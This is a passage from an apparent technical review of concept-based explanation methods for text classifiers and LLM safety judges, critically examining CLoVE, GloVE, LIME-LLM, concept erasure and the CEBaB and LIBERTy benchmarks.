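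Linear removal can also take out too little. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that nonlinear classifiers can still recover a concept afterwards. This matters less just before the last layer, which only computes weighted sums. But an earlier layer may already have used gender to make a biography's representation more like a paralegal's, and removing gender afterwards won't undo that. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that a δ of zero shows only that the last layer did not use the concept.

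### Representations without a text

If every biography says "he" or "she", there may be no biography whose representation has gender set to zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce representations unlike any that arise naturally. Such representations are sometimes harmless, but they can also activate parts of a network that normally stay inactive. This can't happen when only the last layer remains to run, but that layer's output for such a representation may still not correspond to any text.

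In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) train a language model to turn altered representations back into readable text. After they shifted the representations of men's biographies towards "female", people judged 86% of the resulting texts to be about women, compared with 10% of the originals. But other details changed too. A Florida lawyer with a general practice became a woman who handles family law and child custody, and doctors often lost their title and became "Ms".

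If the explained model predicts occupations, a changed job in the biography is a serious problem, because the measured effect of "gender" then includes the effect of the different job. The language model that writes the text may cause some of these changes, since it sometimes alters numbers and places even when the representation is unchanged. It also produces a text for any representation it gets, so a readable biography doesn't prove that a real text could have the altered representation.

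## CLoVE: reasons for and against a safety classifier's verdict

CLoVE (Contrastive Local Verifiable Explanations) has a language model propose concepts for each text, whereas in CAT and the gender experiments someone had to choose them in advance. It uses only the outputs of the model being explained. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues developed it at IBM to explain judges, which are language models that evaluate texts against a criterion (*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, 2025). The two judges in their experiments, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, label texts as harmful or harmless so that a company can keep harmful ones out of its chatbot.

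One judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE's explanation was that the judge labelled it harmful BECAUSE of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", DESPITE "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

A counterfactual text shows one way to flip the label, whereas this format lists reasons for and against it. Gajcin and colleagues expect the DESPITE part to help developers repair a criterion. If a judge flags "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" because of the weapon and despite the video game, the criterion was probably too broad, and the developer could exclude fictional contexts from it.

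### From a prompt to two lists of reasons

If the judge gives the text x the label y_i, and C(x|y_j) is the set of concepts that support label y_j, the explanation is

E(x, y_i) = BECAUSE C(x|y_i) DESPITE C(x|y_j) for every other label y_j

CLoVE looks for the concepts separately for each label:

1. A language model called the generator writes down reasons why the text might deserve the label. A second prompt condenses them into a few concepts. The generator is not the judge itself, because many guardrail models can only output labels.
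2. LIME, a feature attribution method, finds the words that move the judge towards the label. For the fish question, it found "cut off" for "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" for "harmless".
3. Another prompted language model, the verifier, gets one concept and the list of words, and answers whether the words support the concept. CLoVE discards the concept if they don't.

The generator is instructed to give reasons for both labels, so "culinary context" can appear in the explanation even if it didn't affect the judge's verdict. Gajcin and colleagues distrust language models' explanations of their own decisions because these can be persuasive without being connected to the real reasons. But a separate generator is even further from the decision, since only LIME's list of words links its concepts to the judge.

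### How LIME finds influential words

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in 2016. It makes many copies of a text, deletes random words from each, and runs the explained model on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results by choosing the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − w₀ − w·z′)²

Here z is an altered copy and f(z) is the probability the explained model gives to the label. The list z′ has a 1 for each remaining word and a 0 for each deleted word, w₀ is a constant, and π(z) gives more influence to copies closer to the original. A word with a large positive weight supports the label, and one with a negative weight counts against it.

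Suppose that a judge gives these probabilities for "harmful" when LIME deletes "cut off", "fish" or both from the question:

| What remains | Probability of "harmful" |
|---|---|
| "cut off" and "fish" | 80% |
| only "cut off" | 90% |
| only "fish" | 20% |
| neither | 50% |

If all four copies count equally, each phrase's weight is the average change in probability when the phrase is included. "Cut off" raises the probability by 60 points when "fish" is there and by 40 when it isn't, so its weight is +50 points. "Fish" lowers the probability by 10 points when "cut off" is there and by 30 when it isn't, so its weight is −20 points. This average overstates the effect of "fish" in the original question, where deleting it raises the probability by only 10 points.

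LIME also ranks words even when they have little effect on the verdict. If a judge were so certain of "harmful" that no deletion made a noticeable difference, LIME would still rank some words highest for "harmless". CLoVE's verifier gets the words without their weights, so it would accept a concept based on such a word.

### Fluent rewrites instead of deleted words

Deleting words also produces texts that nobody would write. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how "The movie was bad" can become "movie bad". LIME then fits its weights to the classifier's unreliable outputs for such fragments.

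Their method, LIME-LLM, still selects which words to hide in each copy, but has a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) fill the gaps without changing any other words. An earlier method, LLiMe, let the language model paraphrase freely, so several features changed at once and it was hard to tell which one had mattered. LIME-LLM writes 20 copies per text, half meant to preserve the original label and half meant to change it. In the second half, the language model may not replace an important word with a synonym, since swapping "terrible" for "poor" would not change the label.

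Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts from three collections, using BERT-based classifiers. They compared each method's word weights with the words people had marked as the reason for the label. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random weights would score 0.5.

| Method | Film review sentences (SST-2) | Ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) |
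|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.598 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.391 |

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM beat ordinary LIME by 34% on the film reviews and by 135% on the ungrammatical sentences, which implies LIME scores of about 0.51 and 0.25. A score of 0.25 is much worse than chance, so LIME must have ranked the marked words systematically low. The cause may be how the comparison treated positive and negative weights, more than the quality of LIME.

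Agreement with people's reasons measures how plausible an explanation is, and the test included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. People's reasons are a poor standard for judging explanations of a safety classifier that flags a question about cooking fish.

Fluent rewriting can credit the wrong word with supporting a label. If LIME-LLM replaces "warm" with "superb" in the restaurant review, the label flips, and the linear model counts "warm" as support for "negative", although it was praise. Plain deletion avoids this error because removing "warm" lowers the score.

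CLoVE can use any attribution method in place of LIME. A better method would improve the list of words, but the verifier would use the list in the same way.

### What "verified" means

Comparing CLoVE with earlier methods, Gajcin and colleagues write that it verifies that its concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome". The published algorithm cannot establish this. Its verifier receives only a concept and a list of words. CLoVE runs the judge on the original text and on LIME's copies with missing words, but never on a text with the concept changed, so it cannot check whether that change flips the label. The paper refers to an appendix for its prompts and settings, but the posted version, from October 2025, ends with the references.

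Gajcin and colleagues also describe the verifier more modestly, as protection against concepts the generator made up, and it is a reasonable method for that. If the influential words include "murder" and "stabbing", the concept "violent language" has some basis in the text, but the verifier should remove "racial slur", which has none.

Many concepts can fit the same words, though. Suppose a judge labels a question harmful exactly when it contains "cut off". LIME will return "cut off" for the fish question, and a verifier could easily agree that this phrase supports the concept "cutting off heads". The following rewrites show that the judge's decision does not depend on that concept.

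| Question | Is it about cutting off heads? | Contains "cut off"? | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking? | yes | yes | harmful |
| How do I cut off the stalks of some leeks I am cooking? | no | yes | harmful |
| How do I remove the heads of some fish I am cooking? | yes | no | harmless |

Removing the heads from the question doesn't flip the label, but some edits that keep them do. A developer who believed the explanation might add an exception for preparing fish, and the judge would still block people who ask about leeks.

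The check can also reject a concept that did matter. A judge might flag a message because the writer seems to be planning to hide a crime, even though each sentence is innocent on its own. No short list of words supports that concept, so the verifier would probably discard it. The check therefore favours concepts that can be identified by particular words.

### The missing test

Like CAT's topics, CLoVE's concepts need a test with several wordings of the same change. For "cutting off heads", it could go like this:

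1. Run the judge on the original question several times. If the label varies, use the share of runs that return "harmful" in the steps below.
2. Write perhaps ten questions that drop the concept and keep the rest, such as "How do I cut off the fins of some fish I am cooking?"
3. Write ten more that keep the concept but express it in other words, such as "What is the best way to behead a trout before I poach it?"
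4. Ask someone who doesn't know the judge's labels to confirm that the concept is absent from the first group and present in the second, and that all the questions are still about cooking.
5. Run the judge on both groups. The concept probably mattered if most labels flip in the first group and few do in the second.
6. If removing a single BECAUSE concept doesn't flip the label, remove all of them together, since each may be enough without the others.

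DESPITE concepts need a different test, because removing a reason for "harmless" should raise the judge's probability of "harmful" rather than flip the label. If "culinary context" counted against the label, that probability should rise when the question ends after "fish". Strengthening the context, for example by putting "I am following a recipe for fish stock" in front of the question, should lower the probability or flip the label. If the judge returns only labels, only strengthening the context is a useful test.

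Some concepts are too closely connected to test separately. For example, it is hard to write about beheading without distressing imagery, so a test would remove both together. The explanation should treat them as one reason.

The test would take little compute. Testing the fish explanation would take about 80 runs of the judge, with 20 questions for each BECAUSE concept and perhaps as many for each DESPITE concept. LIME already runs the judge on many altered copies of every text. Most of the work would be writing and checking the questions, and a language model could draft them.

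### Do judges respond to the concepts in their criteria?

The generator's reasons would often be right anyway if judges decided as a careful reader would. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does so when it judges medical advice. The test used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. A criterion might require the answer to name a suitable drug and the correct dose.

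For each of 500 conversations, they picked one criterion and had another language model, Mistral-7B, write two answers, one to meet the criterion and one to break it. They inspected the answers by hand, and the judge then evaluated each one separately. This is close to the test that CLoVE lacks, since the researchers change a named concept and run the judge again. The table gives the results for the 493 valid pairs.

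| Judge's verdicts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the answer written to meet the criterion and failed the other | 186 | 37.7% |
| Failed the answer written to meet the criterion and passed the other | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

The verdict stayed the same in 219 pairs, or 44.4%. (Bagaria and colleagues give 39.6%, which doesn't match their counts.) A judge that tossed a coin for every answer would get about 25% of the pairs right, reverse 25% and leave half unchanged, so this judge did slightly better than chance. It passed 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to break it.

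Some of these failures may not be due to the judge. Mistral-7B is a small model and may have written answers that only partly met or broke the criterion. The settings the researchers list for all their models also include some randomness, so the judge might have given a different verdict on an identical answer. Qwen2.5-7B is also much weaker than the best current models. Still, an explanation that named the criterion as the reason for this judge's verdict would often be wrong.

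Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion in 1,000 conversations, with answers from the language models Gemma and LLaMA. The verdict changed as it should in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's. In most cases (82.4% and 64.7%, respectively), the judge found that the answer met neither the original criterion nor the reversed one, which is impossible if the two are exact opposites.

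This matters for the DESPITE part of an explanation, because the developer in the Minecraft case is supposed to get a better judge by rewriting the criterion. *LPG* (2026), a paper on guardrail models that follow a written list of rules, reports a more direct test. The researchers took texts that broke some of the rules and deleted just those rules, so the texts were now allowed. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its label to "safe" for 64% of the texts, and for 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which is specialised for this task, did so for only 36%.

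When the researchers deleted the whole list of rules, these models labeled nearly everything safe, so they do make some use of the rules. But DynaGuard-8B evidently bases many verdicts on its training or on the rest of the list. Changing a criterion as a DESPITE clause advises may therefore have no effect, and a developer has to run the judge again with the new criterion to find out.

### Supporting and contradicting evidence

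CLoVE calls for reasons both for and against a verdict. A language model that explains its own label in ordinary prose can mention some of the evidence and leave out the rest. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) examined which evidence such explanations include. DeepSeek-R1 labelled and explained 25,000 film reviews from IMDb, 7,458 news items from AG News and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies.

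Patil trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks to decide which words count as evidence. For each text, Patil used them to find the words that most strongly supported a label and those that most strongly contradicted it, then counted how many of each appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. In all three collections, the explanations contained more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones when DeepSeek-R1's label was correct than when it was wrong.

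Patil's procedure defines support relative to the label that the linear classifier predicted. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels a business story "world" and cites the word "minister", while the linear classifier correctly predicts "business". "Minister" then counts as contradicting evidence, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer. Contradicting evidence in the explanation of a mistake therefore doesn't show that the language model doubted its answer, because explanations that only defended its own labels would produce the same pattern.

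Patil also checked whether the words affected DeepSeek-R1 itself by deleting them from AG News items. The model's accuracy was 84.8% without the main supporting words, 85.4% without the same number of random words, and 87.7% without the contradicting words. On average, deleting the supporting words made hardly any more difference than deleting random ones, so finding a supporting word in an explanation is little evidence that the word decided the label.

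### GloVE: from single verdicts to rules

A company that uses a judge usually wants to know how the judge behaves in general. GloVE (Global Verifiable Explanations) merges many CLoVE explanations into a short list of rules.

GloVE starts with a graph in which each point is a concept, and the concepts are grouped by the label they support. Arrows connect an explanation's BECAUSE concepts with its DESPITE concepts. GloVE then picks a cluster of similar concepts from one group and asks a language model to suggest names for it. FactReasoner, a program that estimates whether one statement implies another, counts how many of the cluster's concepts each name fits. The name that fits the most concepts replaces them in the graph, and GloVE repeats the process.

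In an example from the paper, the cluster contains the use of the terms "choke", "smash" and "shoot", and "violent terminology" is chosen over "physical violence" and "mentions shooting". This turns "harmful BECAUSE term 'choke' used DESPITE judo manoeuvre" into "harmful IF violent terminology DESPITE sports context".

The new rule covers many prompts that the old explanation did not. Gajcin and colleagues prove that the rules keep the BECAUSE and DESPITE structure of the local explanations and a minimum degree of similarity to their content. This does not guarantee that the rules describe the judge correctly. If "choke" were the only violent term that affected the judge's verdict, the merged rule would be wrong even though every merge was correct.

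The same concepts can also appear on opposite sides of two explanations. Suppose the judge labels a similar question about trout as harmless, and CLoVE's explanation is BECAUSE "culinary context" DESPITE "cutting off heads". This is the explanation for the fish question with the two concepts swapped, and we can't tell from either one why the judge treated the fish and the trout differently. GloVE can turn the two explanations into rules that contradict each other whenever both concepts are present.

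Knowing how much each concept counts would help. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, by Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, also uses a language model to identify concepts. These concepts distinguish the answers a judge prefers from those it rejects, and a regression models how they relate to the preferences. Like GloVE, the method gives both local and global explanations. Regression only finds associations, though, so the method would still need a test that changes the concept.

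### How well the rules match the judge

Fidelity is the share of texts for which GloVE's rules and the judge give the same label. It is better evidence than the verifier's approval because it compares the explanation with the judge's decisions. In the main results, fidelity ranges from 0.71 to 0.98 for Granite Guardian and from 0.57 to 0.97 for LlamaGuard, depending on the collection of texts. The values in the table differ slightly because they come from a second experiment, in which Gajcin and colleagues also ran GloVE without FactReasoner.

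| Collection | Granite Guardian, full GloVE | Granite Guardian, no FactReasoner | LlamaGuard, full GloVE | LlamaGuard, no FactReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| BeaverTails | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| HarmBench | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
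| XSTest | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The highest values come from collections made up mainly or entirely of harmful requests. On these, a single rule that always answers "harmful" would also do very well, because it would agree with the judge whenever the judge was right. The SimpleSafetyTests results allow a rough estimate of that rule's score. Without FactReasoner, the rules' accuracy was 94 points below Granite Guardian's, so Granite Guardian must have labelled at least 94% of the prompts harmful. (The paper prints this difference as −0.94, which would be a gain under its own formula, but then Granite Guardian would have missed nearly every harmful prompt.) The constant rule would therefore score at least 0.94, compared with 0.99 for GloVE.

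On OpenAIMod, a rule that always answers "harmless" would have agreed with LlamaGuard more often than the full GloVE did. The version without FactReasoner agreed with LlamaGuard on 73% of the texts, but its F1 score, which counts only agreement on "harmful", was 0. All of that agreement was therefore on texts LlamaGuard considered harmless, so the constant rule would have agreed on at least 73% of the texts, compared with 56% for the full GloVE.

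XSTest is designed to find models that refuse harmless requests, so it is the most relevant collection for understanding mistakes like the one about the fish. GloVE matched Granite Guardian on 71% of these prompts and LlamaGuard on 57%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip.

Gajcin and colleagues also compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from influential words. GloVE had higher fidelity for Granite Guardian on every collection. The results for LlamaGuard were mixed, and GELPE agreed with the judge more often on OpenAIMod and XSTest.

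### What the FactReasoner comparison shows

Gajcin and colleagues say that removing FactReasoner lowered fidelity for Granite Guardian on all collections, but on HarmBench fidelity rose from 0.93 to 1. The large falls on AgentHarm and SimpleSafetyTests are less informative than their size suggests, because nearly every prompt in those collections is harmful. Rules that lean towards "harmless" get nearly all of them wrong, so a single bad tendency could explain both falls. For LlamaGuard, fidelity fell clearly on two collections, rose on two others and barely changed on the rest.

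The comparison also tests only FactReasoner, which checks whether a cluster's name fits its concepts. For single verdicts, the relevant check is CLoVE's own verifier, which compares concepts with LIME's words. Gajcin and colleagues kept this verifier in every run, so we don't know whether it improves the explanations.

### Rules that stay the same when the judge changes

In another experiment, Gajcin and colleagues altered 100 texts from each of five collections, for example by adding unrelated material before and after the text, replacing words with synonyms or inserting punctuation. They compared how the accuracy of the judge and of GloVE's rules changed. They consider it a strength of GloVE that its accuracy never fell by more than 10 points.

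But an explanation is supposed to follow the model it explains. When the researchers surrounded the OpenAIMod texts with unrelated material, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points, while that of the rules rose by 4. When they inserted punctuation, Granite Guardian's accuracy rose by 19 points and that of the rules fell by 2. In both cases something other than the named concepts clearly influenced the judge, and the rules gave no sign of it. Someone who relied on them would think Granite Guardian far more stable than it is. (For XSTest, every change in the table is exactly zero, for both judges and all seven alterations, which is more likely to be an error than a result.)

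### Can people use the rules?

Researchers often test whether people have learned anything from an explanation by asking them to predict the model's behaviour. Gajcin et al. asked 18 of their colleagues to guess how the judge would label ten prompts from XSTest. One group saw GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's.

The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups were the same size, each made 90 guesses, so two percentage points is about two guesses. The study had no group without an explanation, so possibly neither method helped.

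Gajcin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GloVE marginally improved people's understanding of the judge, but the difference is too small to support that conclusion. They are more cautious when they discuss limitations, and acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules. Participants rated GloVE higher on every satisfaction question, but the difference was significant only for usefulness (p = 0.04). With several questions and so few participants, one such result could easily be due to chance.

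## CEBaB and LIBERTy: checking explanations against known changes of concept

Suppose someone claims that a classifier's verdict on a restaurant review depended more on the food than on the service. To check this, we would want the review that the same customer would have written after a better meal, but that review does not exist because the customer ate only one meal.

If we instead compare reviews of good food with reviews of bad food, we attribute part of the effect of the service to the food, because restaurants that cook badly often serve badly too. If the five-word restaurant classifier again uses the logistic function, the probability of "positive" is 0.03 for a review with bland food and slow service, and 0.82 for one with fine food and warm service. In a collection of only these two kinds of review, we would attribute the whole difference of 0.79 to the food.

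The CEBaB and LIBERTy benchmarks supply pairs of texts that differ by a known change of concept. For CEBaB, people rewrote real restaurant reviews. For LIBERTy, a language model writes both versions of each text from a set of equations. Researchers can then compare an explanation with the measured effect of the change on the classifier. Gajcin and colleagues did not make this comparison for CLoVE's concepts.

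### The effect of changing one concept

The individual concept effect is the explained model's output on the counterfactual text minus its output on the original:

effect(x, c → c′) = f(x_{c→c′}) − f(x)

Here c is the concept's value in the original text x, c′ is its new value, and x_{c→c′} is the text with the new value. The table applies this to the review "The food was bland but the service was warm".

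| Change | Score | Probability of "positive" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | 0.38 | |
| food: bland → fine | +1.5 | 0.82 | +0.44 |
| service: warm → superb | +1 | 0.73 | +0.35 |

Both edits flip the label, but the food edit has the larger effect. These numbers hold only for this review and these changes. If "bland" became "superb", the effect of the food would be +0.61. In the earlier review with slow service, changing "bland" to "fine" made a difference of only 0.15. Averaging the individual effects over many texts gives a global effect.

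A classifier returns a probability for each label, so the effect of a change also has one value per label. The effect of changing the food is +0.44 for "positive" and −0.44 for "negative".

The formula gives the wrong answer if the edit is confounded, meaning it also changes something that does not depend on the concept. Suppose an editor who should improve only the food writes "The food was fine and the service was superb". The probability rises to 0.95, and the food appears to have an effect of +0.58. The flip test doesn't reveal the mistake, because the label flips with or without the extra praise for the service.

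### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB* from 2,299 OpenTable reviews. They asked people to rewrite each review as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, noise or ambiance) had been different and everything else the same. The new value could be positive, negative or unknown, where unknown meant leaving the aspect out.

For example, the made-up review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars. It gets two if the lobster is terrible instead, and five if the waiter is friendly. The finished collection has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the four aspects of each text, and five people rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

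The labels also help exclude confounded edits. Abraham and colleagues pair two versions of a review only if their labels differ in a single aspect. This excludes an edit that improves the service along with the food, but not one that makes the whole review more enthusiastic.

A BERT classifier was trained to predict the stars. The table compares how its predictions changed within the pairs with how the stars that people gave changed.

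| Aspect, from negative to positive | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

BERT ranked the concepts in the same order as the human raters did, but it gave service about 45% more weight (1.42, compared with 0.98 for the raters). A faithful explanation of BERT therefore has to give 1.42 for service. A figure of 0.98 would be wrong for the classifier, even though it matches the raters.

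Abraham and colleagues score an explanation method by how far its estimate of each individual effect is from the measured effect. Both are vectors, and they measure the distance between them in three ways. Cosine distance compares only the vectors' directions, the difference in length compares only their sizes, and Euclidean distance is sensitive to both.

CEBaB tested six published methods and a simple matching baseline. To estimate the effect of better food, the baseline picks another real review with good food and the same values for the other aspects, then subtracts the classifier's output on the original review from its output on the match. For the restaurant review, it might pick "The soup was superb and the waiter was friendly". The classifier gives this 0.95, so the baseline would estimate +0.58 instead of +0.44.

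The baseline is crude, but it beat most of the published methods. INLP, which removes a concept from the model's representation, matched it on direction. The only other method to match it on any measure was S-Learner, a regression on the aspect labels.

The comparison was slightly uneven. The baseline and S-Learner are given the aspect's current value and its new one. Three of the methods that did worse, TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM, are given neither, so they can't distinguish a change that makes the food good from one that removes any mention of it. This is a real weakness in a method meant to answer contrastive questions, but what these methods show about the classifier may still be accurate in other respects.

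Such pairs can also be used to train an explanation method. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) train a second network, the proxy, to copy the explained model. Given an original review, the proxy learns to return the explained model's output for it. Given the same review and a marker for "food becomes positive", it learns to return the explained model's output for the rewritten review. The proxy can then estimate the effect of that change on a new review without anyone rewriting the text. They report the best results on CEBaB at the time, both with human rewrites and with matched reviews as training pairs. However, the proxy can only handle changes it has a marker for, and it predicts the explained model's response without testing it.

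### From equations to texts

CEBaB's reviews are short and cover only four concepts, and paying people to rewrite texts is expensive. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, therefore have the language model GPT-4o write all the texts. They first specify a causal graph, in which arrows show which concepts influence which. Each concept has an equation that computes its value from the concepts that influence it and a random term, ε.

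One of the three datasets consists of interviews in which someone from the HR department asks a nurse about her or his background and current post, and the label says whether the nurse will experience no violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence. Two of its equations are

department = round(0.5·gender + 0.4·race + 0.4 + ε_D)

violence = round(0.5·(gender + department) − 0.2·(age + race + licence + tenure + seniority) + 0.8 + ε_V)

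Every value is a numeric code. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and department is 0 for family practice, 1 for intensive care, 2 for psychiatry and 3 for emergency. The program moves any result outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted code. The graph follows a study of nurses in Minnesota, but Toker and colleagues don't claim that the equations hold for real hospitals.

To find out what would change if a male nurse were a woman, they do the following:

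1. They keep all the random terms at the values that produced the original case.
2. They set gender to its new value.
3. They recompute every concept that depends on gender.
4. GPT-4o writes a new interview from the new values.

One example in LIBERTy is James, a 43-year-old African American nurse in psychiatry. Suppose his random terms were 0.8 for department and 0.4 for violence. The first equation gives 1.7 for his department, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. With his other codes, the second equation gives 2.1, which rounds to 2, the code for physical violence. If James had been a woman, the first equation would give 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. The second would then give 1.1, which rounds to 1, the code for verbal violence. The published counterfactual interview is also with a female nurse in intensive care.

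The original and counterfactual texts also need to stay comparable. GPT-4o always chooses the most likely next word, so that chance plays no part in the writing. Alone, this would produce the same dull text for every nurse with the same values. GPT-4o is therefore also given a persona, such as a nurse who came to the job from another career, and a template for how the conversation unfolds. Both stay the same in the counterfactual text.

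The other two datasets work in the same way:

- **Disease detection** consists of posts to a medical forum, and the label is migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Here the disease determines the symptoms, so changing a symptom doesn't change the correct label.
- **CV screening** consists of personal statements from job applicants, with three grades of quality as labels. Race and gender affect the grade only through education.

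Each dataset has between 932 and 1,317 test pairs, and the texts average more than 300 words. Toker and colleagues explained the predictions of five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on 1,500 texts per dataset, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only an instruction.

### The right size and the right order

LIBERTy has two measures. Error distance is the average of CEBaB's three distances, so a perfect explanation gets 0. Order-faithfulness checks whether an explanation correctly ranks two changes by their effects. For each label, one subtracts the measured effect of the second change from that of the first, and does the same with the explanation's two estimates. The score is the share of labels for which the two differences have the same sign, averaged over texts and pairs of changes, so a perfect explanation gets 1.

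The two measures can give conflicting results. In the restaurant review, the effects on "positive" were +0.44 for the food and +0.35 for the service. The table shows two possible explanations.

| Explanation | Food | Service | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.35 | +0.44 | 0.08 | 0 |
| B | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.23 | 1 |

Explanation A is much closer to the true numbers, but it puts the two effects in the wrong order, so a restaurant owner who relied on it would start with the waiters. Explanation B badly underestimates both effects but still identifies the more important one. Order-faithfulness can also be used to test methods whose importance scores have their own scale and can't be compared with probabilities.

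### Which methods came closest

Toker and colleagues tested seven methods on individual texts. Five of them look for matches, as CEBaB's baseline does, in a pool of 500 texts, and average over the three best ones. They differ in what they count as similar:

- **FT Match** uses the representations of a DeBERTa model trained on the same labels as the explained models.
- **ConVecs** and **Approx** use classifiers that predict the concepts, and look for texts in which all the other concepts agree.
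- **ST Match** and **PT Match** use general-purpose representations of the text.

The sixth method, counterfactual generation, uses another language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to edit the original text. The seventh, LEACE, removes the concept from the representation of the model being explained. It could be applied only to the disease dataset, where a symptom can be absent, and only to the trained models. Each cell in the table gives the error distance, followed by order-faithfulness.

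| Method | All models and datasets | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5 | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | 0.34 / 0.74 | 0.48 / 0.70 | 0.39 / 0.75 | 0.16 / 0.88 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 / 0.69 | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.47 / 0.71 | 0.34 / 0.78 |
| Approx | 0.45 / 0.69 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.38 / 0.76 |
| ST Match | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.55 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.69 |
| PT Match | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.68 |
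| Counterfactual generation | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.59 |
| LEACE | 0.65 / 0.46 | – | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.42 |

FT Match is clearly the best method on average, but its excellent result for DeBERTa-v3 is weak evidence of how well it would do on other models. It judges similarity with a DeBERTa model trained on the same task, which is almost a copy of the model being explained. For GPT-4o, its lead over the other matching methods is small. On CVs, counterfactual generation had a lower error for GPT-4o than FT Match (0.43 against 0.50), although FT Match ordered the effects somewhat better.

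Guessing the order of two effects would be right about half the time. Counterfactual generation and LEACE do no better on average, and counterfactual generation scored only 0.10 for Llama-3.1 on the disease posts. A score that low means that either the method is systematically wrong or the measure is flawed. Ties are a likely cause. If two of Gemini's edits leave Llama's output unchanged, both estimated effects are zero, so the difference between them has no sign and can't match the sign of the measured difference. Matching rarely produces exact ties because it averages over three different texts.

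Toker and colleagues tried four instructions for Gemini on the CVs. For the main experiments, they chose the one that lists which concepts must stay fixed and which may change as a result, and they describe it as the best. In their results, an instruction called "Fix All", which despite its name allows for other concepts needing adjustment, had a slightly lower error (0.54 against 0.57). The difference is too small to change the ranking of the methods.

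The global explanations lead to a similar ranking. In one example, the three concepts with the largest average effects on GPT-4o's assessment of CVs were work experience, education and race. FT Match ranked education, work experience and age highest, while counterfactual generation ranked education, work experience and socioeconomic status highest. An employer who relied on either method would not have learned that race was among the top three.

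### Direct and indirect effects

When James becomes a woman in LIBERTy, she also moves to intensive care. The measured effect is therefore the total effect of gender, including its indirect effect through the department. In the equation for violence, the value before rounding falls from 2.1 to 1.1. Half of that drop comes directly from gender and half from the change of department.

People who ask whether a model discriminates usually want the direct effect, which is whether the model would have treated a woman in the same job differently. The equation itself would have given 1.6 for her, which still rounds to physical violence, so its result would not have changed. The total effect is how the prediction would have changed if the nurse had been a woman all along, with whatever career would have followed. An explanation can give either effect, but it has to state which one.

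Approx and ConVecs look for texts in which all the other concepts agree, so for James they would look for a woman in psychiatry. They therefore estimate something close to the direct effect, but LIBERTy compares their estimate with the total effect. This mismatch may partly explain why they do worse than FT Match.

Counterfactual generation has a related problem, which is that Gemini has no access to the equations. It may change the department, but its edit is only a guess about whether a female James would work in intensive care. Toker and colleagues attribute its poor results to this. They contrast it with CEBaB, where earlier research had found that a language model's edits explained a classifier better than matching did. CEBaB's human writers edited the texts as lightly as a language model would, so Toker and colleagues think that test favored methods that imitate human editing.

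That may be true of the interviews and the CVs, but it doesn't fit the disease posts. In those posts, only sensitivity to light and nasal congestion influence another symptom (headache), so Gemini has little to infer. Yet counterfactual generation did worst on them, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. Something else must contribute to the failure, perhaps the ties or the way GPT-4o writes the reference texts.

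### Are the synthetic texts a fair reference?

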